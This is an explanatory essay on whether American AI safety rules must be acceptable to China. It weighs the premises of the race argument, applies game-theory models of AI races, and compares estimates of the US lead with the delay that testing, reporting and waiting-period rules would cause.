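# Whether AI Safety Rules Can Be Made Acceptable to China, and What That Requirement Does to Regulation

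## The argument that safety rules must suit China

The China argument against regulating artificial intelligence (AI) is that a country which restricts its own AI companies will fall behind China unless China accepts the same limits. Opponents of AI safety rules use it, and so do many people who would like such rules in principle. "Safety" here means protection against large-scale harm: an AI system that escapes human control, an attack on vital computer networks, or help with a biological weapon. Rules on bias, copyright or privacy mostly raise other questions. People in China also debate whether their country can put safety first without losing to America, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

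### The technology and the actors

The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by running a learning program over enormous quantities of data. This produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training and running a model both require compute, which is computing power, mostly specialised chips. The US developer Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, and the United States has far more of it than China.

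Some developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone can then download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Fortune figure that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed some 16 million such exchanges with its models to Chinese companies, about 13 million of them to one developer, MiniMax. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites these numbers and uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for the whole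 advantage of following close behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, theft, the use of published research and the purchase of training material at a fraction of its original price. A follower who drafts moves at a speed that depends partly on the leader's, which complicates the China argument considerably.

The main actors are these:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the leading US developers. They compete with Chinese companies, so they stand to gain from measures that hold those companies back and to lose from rules that bind only Americans.
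- DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax are among the leading Chinese developers.
- The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips. Its reach can extend to models: in mid-2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts.
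- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the rules that bind Chinese AI companies at home.
- China's Foreign Ministry states the country's position on international AI rules and deals with other governments about them.

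### The premises

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) summarizes the argument as he often hears it. America must slow AI development before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does. China won't slow down, so America can't.

The word "can't" covers a missing step, because nothing physically prevents a country from slowing down alone. People who say this mean that the price would be too high, and that needs a premise of its own. Written out in full, the argument runs:

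1. Advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify a limit.
2. A limit slows down whoever adopts it.
3. China will not adopt the limit.
4. Losing the lead to China would be worse than the danger the limit guards against.
5. Therefore the United States should not adopt the limit.

Premise 1 distinguishes the argument from scepticism about AI risk, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no need to mention China. President Trump has taken both positions, which need separate replies. He has called AI fear a "hoax", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports, and has also declared that "whoever wins AI wins".

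Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If a limit slows the United States and China does not adopt it, the gap between them narrows, but the United States could still be ahead, and premise 4 is about losing the lead. The conclusion follows only if the rule would delay the United States by more than its current lead, which most estimates put at some months, and if China's own progress would continue at the same pace. ChinaTalk calls this second assumption a common intuition and disputes it, arguing that Chinese developers would also slow down if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

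The comparison in premise 4 is also easy to get wrong. A rule should be judged by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe and how much it raises the chance that China overtakes, with each change weighted by how bad the outcome would be. Weighing a whole catastrophe against a whole defeat is a mistake, because hardly any real rule would eliminate the risk of catastrophe or cause the defeat. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be worse than any accident could still want a rule that prevents many accidents and shortens the lead by a week.

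People who assert premise 4 tend to state it in absolute terms. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest single risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes both men and observes that the people telling this story benefit from it. Their interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

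Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment whom Thompson interviewed, thinks the rivalry creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. He doubts, however, that the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else. He says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to believe that such a country could simply disable its rival's deterrent.

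Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that if AI is only as important as electricity or the car, there is not much to win. Edison got rich, but the balance of power did not change, and every developed country now has electricity.

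Together, these objections mean that premise 4 holds only if AI is powerful enough that whoever gets it first dominates, yet manageable enough that the winner stays in charge of it. Such a middle range may well exist. A system that could cripple an enemy's networks would matter greatly in a war, even if it were nowhere near outwitting its operators. But assumptions that raise the stakes of the race don't automatically strengthen the argument, because they usually also raise the danger in premise 1.

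On premise 3, Thompson noticed that many well-informed people in the AI industry told him they were not China experts and then defended a strategy that depends on knowing what China will do. Of the experts he consulted, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics points out that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) as their goal, and that Chinese developers expect to borrow American work on safety and security. Sheehan describes a political leadership that values AI chiefly for helping many industries. Neither observation establishes what Beijing would sign.

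### Overtaking and agreement

People who invoke China often confuse the claim that a rule must not let China overtake the country adopting it with the claim that China must agree to the rule. A country could meet the first requirement while legislating alone, but not the second.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds the claim about overtaking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. By Kumari's account, he accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only within their lead over China, since beyond it Chinese projects could move ahead. The lead therefore limits how much time a country can give to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined US legislation and insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states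 to build AI first". According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answered the China objection by saying that America has other means of restraining China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Those other means include tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation. Both would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the company had listed its shares on Nasdaq earlier in the month the second essay appeared. The New Indian Express also finds a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if a wider lead gives the United States room to slow down, but pursuing both may make China less willing to cooperate later.

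The claim about overtaking depends on premise 4 and on premise 2, read as a question of how much a rule slows the country down. The country can avoid being overtaken, without requiring anything of Beijing, if the rule slows it down little enough or its lead is large enough.

The claim that China must agree is the acceptability requirement, under which a state should adopt a safety rule only if its rival accepts the same or an equivalent limit. The requirement depends mainly on premise 3. It is a reason to open negotiations if China would accept such a limit, but it gives Beijing a veto over American law if China would refuse. The requirement also depends on reading premises 2 and 4 very strictly, so that no loss of time is tolerable. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a country comfortably ahead should wait for anyone's consent.

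Another reason for wanting China's agreement does not depend on who is ahead. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* points out that a catastrophic loss of control would not stop at the borders of the countries that had agreed to prevent it, and that a biological weapon designed with a frontier model threatens people regardless of their government's alliances. If the danger can come from any frontier developer, American rules address only part of it. This is a good argument for seeking a wider agreement, but it hardly justifies having no rule in the meantime, since fewer careless developers is better than more, unless American restraint brings forward a more reckless Chinese project. In that case premise 2 matters again, and one needs to know how much delay the rule would cause.

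### How unequally it bears on different rules

People often make the China argument against "regulation" in general, though the rules under discussion slow companies down by very different amounts.

Reporting duties hardly slow AI developers. Astral Codex Ten lists the requirements shared by the best-known American bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The largest developers must publish a safety policy, refrain from punishing whistleblowers, and tell the government if a model proves capable of causing mass casualties or does something of the kind during testing. A company that reports an incident can immediately go on training its next model.

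Testing before release takes staff, compute and some time. People at AI companies told Astral Codex Ten that the complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, but even their estimate was small compared with the cost of training a model. But a bad result can delay a release for any length of time if the government has the power to block unsafe models. Amodei's legislative outline includes both independent tests and that power, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

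Competition with China is, however, a reason to support rules on securing model weights. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased weights from theft. Astral Codex Ten notes that a data centre that a hostile AI system cannot hack its way out of is also hard for Chinese spies to hack into. Strict security probably slows researchers' daily work, but the lead over China could also shrink if a rival copied the weights.

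ChinaTalk concludes that delaying releases would probably preserve the real gap between American and Chinese developers and might even widen it. It does not count such delays as pacing, because the American developer keeps building and only the public waits. Meanwhile, Chinese developers have no new model to distil. The American company loses sales, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

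The argument is much stronger against limits on training or on automated AI research. Such limits are meant to address recursive self-improvement, a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. If progress does compound in this way, a delay of a few months at the wrong moment could put the delayed side more than a few months behind. Some supporters of such limits evidently see this problem. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated research, and according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, they wanted this to happen through international coordination.

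A cap on compute restricts the United States where its lead is largest. ChinaTalk partly answers this objection by arguing that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the one before, so a developer that gave up a large share of its chips would lose less ground than one might expect. Most people who propose caps or pauses want China bound as well. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a negotiated limit on how many gigawatts of new data centres the two countries may build, and the campaign group Pause AI asks primarily for an international treaty that China would sign. Premise 3 is an objection to the feasibility of such proposals. If China refuses, the treaty fails and American companies carry on as before. The premise has more force against a purely domestic ban, such as the bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders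 to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, because an act of Congress would not by itself stop a developer in Beijing.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the argument may fit another kind of law better than any of these. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Such rules affect the use of AI in thousands of small organisations, and China's best chance of getting ahead is in using AI, especially in factories and machines.

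## When one state's safety rule depends on another's

A duty to report accidents and a cap on training differ mainly in what a country gives up if it adopts the rule and its rival does not. A simple game between two states shows how large that loss must be before the rival's consent matters.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The United States and China each decide whether to adopt a safety rule. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if both regulate, 9 per cent if only one does, and 10 per cent if neither does. If only one regulates, it also loses G and the other gains G. G covers whatever people fear losing to China, such as markets, military power or the lead in AI.

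Multiplying the cost of a catastrophe by its chance gives each state's expected result:

| | China regulates | China does not regulate |
|---|---|---|
| US regulates | US −2, China −2 | US −9 − G, China −9 + G |
| US does not regulate | US −9 + G, China −9 − G | US −10, China −10 |

If China regulates, the United States gets −2 by regulating and −9 + G by not regulating, so it should regulate if G is below 7. If China does not regulate, the United States gets −9 − G by regulating and −10 by not regulating, so it should regulate only if G is below 1. The same payoffs and thresholds apply to China.

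Below G = 1, each state should regulate regardless of what the other does. China's agreement would still be worth having, because it would cut the American loss from more than 9 to 2, but waiting for it would be a mistake. Neither side needs assurances, inspections or penalties, since neither could gain by cheating. A government that applied the acceptability requirement here would give up a rule that would benefit it even if China didn't regulate.

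Between 1 and 7, each state should regulate if it expects the other to, and otherwise should not. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters who work together to trap a stag all eat well, but a hunter who can't count on the others does better to chase a rabbit. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Jervis used the story to explain why states with a common goal can fail to reach it.

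In this example, a state should regulate if it thinks the chance that its rival will regulate is above (G − 1)/6. That threshold is one in six when G is 2, one in two when G is 4, and five in six when G is 6. Anything that makes a state more confident that its rival will regulate helps, including inspections and visible domestic steps. Penalties are optional, because a state that knows its rival is regulating has no reason to cheat. A conditional rule, which binds only while the rival keeps an equivalent one, also suits this case. But if both states adopt one, neither rule will take effect unless the governments agree on a start date.

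When G is above 7, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that Sheehan sees in the rivalry. Both states stay unregulated and get −10 each, though a deal would give each of them −2. Assurance alone doesn't help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains G − 7 by cheating. If G is 10, the penalty for cheating has to be greater than 3, or greater than 6 if inspectors would catch only half of all violations.

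Verification can also work without a formal penalty if the other state drops its own rule as soon as it detects cheating. If the gains and dangers build up evenly over the life of the agreement and G is 10, cheating benefits a state only if it stays hidden for more than 73 per cent of that time. If G is 31, a quarter of the time is enough. This approach is less effective for a technology in which a short period of cheating secures the full gain.

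The two thresholds depend on how much danger each rule removes. The first state to regulate lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and the second by seven, as one might expect if a single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster. If one state's rule alone brought the chance down to 6 per cent, both thresholds would be 4 and there would be no assurance game. Each state should then regulate even without the other if the handicap is below 4, and neither would regulate without enforcement if it is above 4. Whether an American rule is pointless without China therefore depends on where the danger comes from, as well as on the size of the handicap.

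### Disagreement about which game it is

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar division in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a model they built at RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If one country keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates, it arrives first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either or both reduces each country's payoff by c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less than c.

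In their model, a country should never hold back alone, because one accelerating country is enough to bring on the whole of c, so a lone rule removes none of the danger. In a version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any of them, cooperation is easier to sustain when arrival in a given round is unlikely, because each side then has more future benefits to lose by provoking the other. A bargain may therefore become harder to keep as both governments come to think AGI is close.

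Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the incentive to break out of any treaty would be too strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that quotes him, argues that this depends on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing happens. A state that builds it alone either wins or brings on doom. Breaking an agreement is a bad bet if the chance of doom is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. It reaches 50 per cent only for someone who thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad.

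The post also points out that this formula doesn't include the harm from losing the race. Fear of losing gives a state a reason to race when its rival is racing, but not to break an agreement that its rival is keeping.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect the race to harm them, because following would be worse than leading. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. That holds in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game a pledge only has to change what each side expects the other to do. The disagreement is therefore about which payoffs states face.

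Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that those payoffs are linked. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it also raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. In the worked example, a larger G would then come with a larger cost of catastrophe, which also raises the thresholds.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

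Real developers can be more or less careful, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

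The danger falls as µ rises, because a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Greater enmity increases the danger. The surprising result concerns information. For two teams with µ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- zero if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own;
- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 per cent if every team knows every capability.

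Halving the enmity brings the last two figures down to 19 and 23 per cent.

Knowing every team's capability is dangerous here because the leader can see exactly how close the runner-up is. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could gain by skipping precautions and overtaking it. A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether skipping precautions would change the result, but doing so would certainly make its own AI more dangerous.

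The finding is about knowing a rival's capability, so it shouldn't count against verification in general. The model doesn't cover checking whether a rival is keeping a safety rule, because its teams can't promise a safety level or check one. But an inspector who entered a data centre to check compliance would probably learn something about the rival's capability too.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the result also depends on assuming that the highest score always wins. In its model, luck also affects who wins, and a race is "decisive" if small leads reliably produce victory. Public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races it tends to reduce the danger, because rivals who discover that they are far apart in capability compete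 less.

In their historical cases, the United States sped up both when it learned how close its rival was and when it was misled about this. The Soviet satellite Sputnik showed Washington in 1957 that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own launch. On missiles, Soviet boasting led the US Air Force to believe that it was far behind, and America built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. If the model is right, evidence that China is well behind should make American developers more careful, and evidence that it is only weeks behind could make them less careful.

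### Four parameters and four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a state would gain by pausing its work on superintelligence. Most of the authors are at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint without peer review. Its model has four parameters:

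- the capability gap Δ, which is zero when the two states are level;
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all);
- the cost C of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1;
- the technological uncertainty σ, which makes the stronger side's victory less certain.

Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries no such risk. Suppose the states are level, the prize W is 1 and σ is 0.1. By the preprint's formulas, both states race if the cost of catastrophe, C, is below about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the outcome is Trust, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above 8.9 the outcome is Safe Harmony, in which each state pauses whatever the other does. The worked example has the same three cases,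 but here the cost of catastrophe varies while the prize stays fixed.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, can occur only if there is a gap between the leader and the laggard. If Δ is 0.2, the leader would win an even race 88 per cent of the time. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if the laggard races. The laggard does race, because the leader's pause raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

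Trust replaces Preemption at a lower cost if winning matters less or success is less certain. When neither state is ahead, lowering W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 roughly halves the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable.

The New Indian Express applies the model to Amodei's first essay on pacing and calls the essay a Subversion document because it assumes that China will not stop. Its columnist argues that Subversion ends when the laggard fears catastrophe more, not when its chip supply falls. That is correct about the laggard's choice. But the formulas also imply that doubling the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts a racing laggard's chance of beating a paused leader from 38 to about 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from almost 6 to about 1 per cent. Chip controls could therefore make an American pause safer even if China still chose to race.

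Pausing looks good because of two assumptions. The first is that a pause removes all the danger. The second is that one of the states still builds superintelligence and gets the prize even when both have paused. The preprint's "moratorium" is therefore closer to careful development than to a ban.

The 15 per cent is also less well supported than the newspaper suggests by calling it a survey median. Roussel and colleagues chose the number themselves, citing surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster on this scale. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable only above a C of about 2.9, but pausing alone would make sense from 5.2 instead of 8.9, because in this model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

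### Unequal players, many firms and different beliefs

The worked example treats the two countries as equal for simplicity, but the United States is ahead. Suppose its lead is comfortable enough that it has only 0.5 at stake, while China has 4. The United States should then regulate whatever China does. China can predict this and should regulate too, since 4 is below 7. A leader with so little at stake can therefore solve the assurance problem by regulating first. If China had 8 at stake, it would stay unregulated, but the United States would still do better by regulating, because it would lose 9.5 instead of 10.

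A laggard's behaviour also depends on how close it is to the leader and how hostile it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a weak or only moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, whereas a strong and very hostile one gambles to get ahead. Similarly, in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind turned to the unsafe action. It moved them 1.5 steps per round, while players who chose the safe action paid 1 and moved one step, and the race carried a final prize of 100. A leader may be able to get such a laggard to leave the race by sharing some technology with it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites work by Stafford and Trager in which the leader gains from this trade, provided the two are not too close.

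Neither country is a single player, of course. Several American companies race against one another as well as against China, and in *Racing to the Precipice* extra teams usually make matters worse. With µ at 2 and e at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent when nobody knows any capability, and from 42 to 67 per cent when everybody knows them all. (If teams know only their own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger when µ is high.)

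Congress, however, can regulate the race between American companies by imposing the same rule on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, without China's agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond a state's borders. A company that fears losing customers to another American company has a good reason to want a common rule, but its fear is little evidence about G, which measures only what the country would lose to China.

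Differences of belief are harder to deal with. Suppose that G is 4 and that Washington accepts the chances in the worked example, while Beijing thinks each of them is five times too high. Washington sees an assurance game. For Beijing the thresholds are 0.2 and 1.4, so it sees a prisoner's dilemma and will cheat on any deal that carries no penalty. Perfect verification would detect the cheating but not prevent it. A penalty above 2.6 would prevent it, as would evidence that persuaded Beijing the danger was real. Washington could just as easily be the state that doubts the danger.

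Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks the same way, and Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as known to both. The preprint also argues that the perceived cost is rising, but it relies mostly on American polls, open letters and new Western institutions. A stable pause would also require Beijing to perceive a high enough cost, and showing that it does would take evidence of Chinese views. Even governments that agree on the danger may respond to it differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

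### The security dilemma

All these games treat the prize as fixed, but each side's efforts to protect itself can change the prize. Jervis's article is about the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to become safer make other states less safe. States that want only security can then drive each other into an arms race. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises his theory, how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether other states can tell the two apart.

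AI does badly on the second count. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help to repair American networks or to break into Chinese ones, and an outsider can't easily tell which use its owner intends. Bauschard argues that the American lead in AI is open to the same misreading, since Americans may regard a large lead as a margin of safety while China could see it as a sign that its time to act is running out. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that even a rumour of an approaching breakthrough could be destabilising, because rivals would act on it before any such system existed.

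Nobody has observed such a reaction to AGI, and a government that expected to lose a war would have strong reasons not to start one. Still, the dilemma affects some measures much more than others. An American test for loss of control gives Beijing little to fear, whereas chip controls that allow time for such tests hold China back directly. The controls widen the gap that protects a leader while it pauses, but they may also increase hostility, which Roussel and colleagues count as part of W. With a gap of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the laggard joins a pause only if it puts the harm from a catastrophe above 2.2 when W is 0.7, and above 3.6 when W is 1.

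## How much of a lead over China a safety rule would cost

Researchers have estimated the American lead and how long a delay various safety rules would cause. The estimates disagree, partly because people mean different things by a month of lead.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has held the top score since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

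Converting scores into months takes some judgement. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that developers release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. The lag looks too short if the Chinese model is compared with the next American model above it, and too long if it is compared with the next one below. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 151.6 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. That puts it five months behind Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, or more than eight months behind GPT-5, which scored 150. The lag can also be estimated from the trend. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the six points between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best American models of the time, come to about five months.

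The same problem affects Epoch AI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which roughly indicates how far behind China is because the best open-weight models in it are Chinese. Epoch once estimated that open models were three months behind, and its estimate for early 2026 is four months. But the average gap in early 2026 was eight points, and the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise that far.

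CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing body, used a different method and got a similar result. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its statistical method treats tasks as exam questions and estimates each model's ability from the ones it gets right. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had been released eight months earlier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of two months.

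Most of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 nearly matched the new GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private software test and 32 per cent to its 71 on hacking challenges. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. In November 2025 it had also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the previous leading Chinese model, and found it behind the best American models.

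The best evidence for a much smaller gap came in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, it finished above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the month before. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the supposed cushion of six to 12 months might have collapsed. But users' votes are weak evidence of ability in hacking or long software projects, where CAISI had found V4 weakest. In December, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* still described Chinese developers as having been around six months behind for some time, and expected the gap to grow.

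Measures based on release dates also miss models that a company has built but not released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese equivalent in February 2027, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If that forecast is right, China will have an equivalent eight months after Anthropic stopped holding Mythos back, but a year after Anthropic first had it. The one-year gap matters more for recursive self-improvement, because a developer can use a model for research before selling access to it.

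None of these measures covers the use of AI in factories and robots, where Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes China as the leader. They also leave out cost, and V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests for which CAISI compared prices. A rule on how frontier developers train and test their models would have little direct effect on these uses or on cost.

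### The cost of testing and reporting

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of required testing from the budgets of two non-profits that already test frontier models, METR and Apollo Research, which he puts at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work and assumes that OpenAI will spend at least $25 billion on training GPT-6, so testing adds about a thousandth to the cost of training. The higher estimate from people at AI companies, which included delay, was 1 per cent. He adds another 1 per cent for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With a total cost of 2 per cent, American developers who could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large.

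Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2 per cent increase in costs would use up three to six days of that lead, and a 10 per cent increase would use up two weeks to a month. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent on top of the last would multiply costs by 2.6 and use up five to ten months.

The estimate for current bills therefore leaves plenty of room for error, but a long accumulation of rules could matter, and Alexander accepts that it could decide a close race. He mainly answers that selling China advanced chips would do far more damage. That is a good reason to worry about chips first, but it doesn't reduce the lead lost to the rules.

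Rohit Krishnan disputes the estimate in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. A budget measures the burden only if a company can separate safety work from its other work, and he thinks no organisation can. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but Krishnan says the strain it puts on the business is far greater than 2.5 per cent. Researchers wait for approvals, lawyers argue over unclear duties, and ambitious young people may prefer jobs with less paperwork. He also expects the rules to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008.

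Krishnan is right that a small team can hold up a large one, but he doesn't estimate the delay, and the 1 per cent that Alexander got from people in the industry already included some delay. A commenter also challenged Krishnan on recruitment, saying that most of the strong researchers he knew wanted AI built with care and that many had gone to Anthropic. Krishnan says that most of the rules now proposed don't seem to have such a large effect.

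His objection is stronger against rules that make a company wait for permission. Matt Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote the rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. If an American licensing system began the same way, uncertainty alone could use up much of the lead, even if the tests took a week.

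### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build its successors is a more expensive kind of rule. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median delays to two milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
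|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI research becomes automated, and the 60–90 day version applies to every small improvement in a model. The ranges around the medians are wide because nobody has observed such a period. By these estimates, the longer wait would use up between a third and three-quarters of a 6.5-month lead if China's progress did not slow.

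Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Amodei called the postponement "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's researchers continue all their other work in the meantime.

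Anthropic has reasons to stress both the delay and its own caution. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. It also notes that no outsider saw the original training date. The number of weeks a company gives up is also a poor measure of how much progress the country loses, because the effect depends on which work stops.

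The most powerful measure in Amodei's plan would let the government block unsafe models, but its effect on the lead over China cannot yet be estimated. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would tie this power to capability thresholds, which he prefers to caps on compute, but that he proposes no values for them. Such a rule could cause no delay for years and then stop a company for as long as the safety problem lasted.

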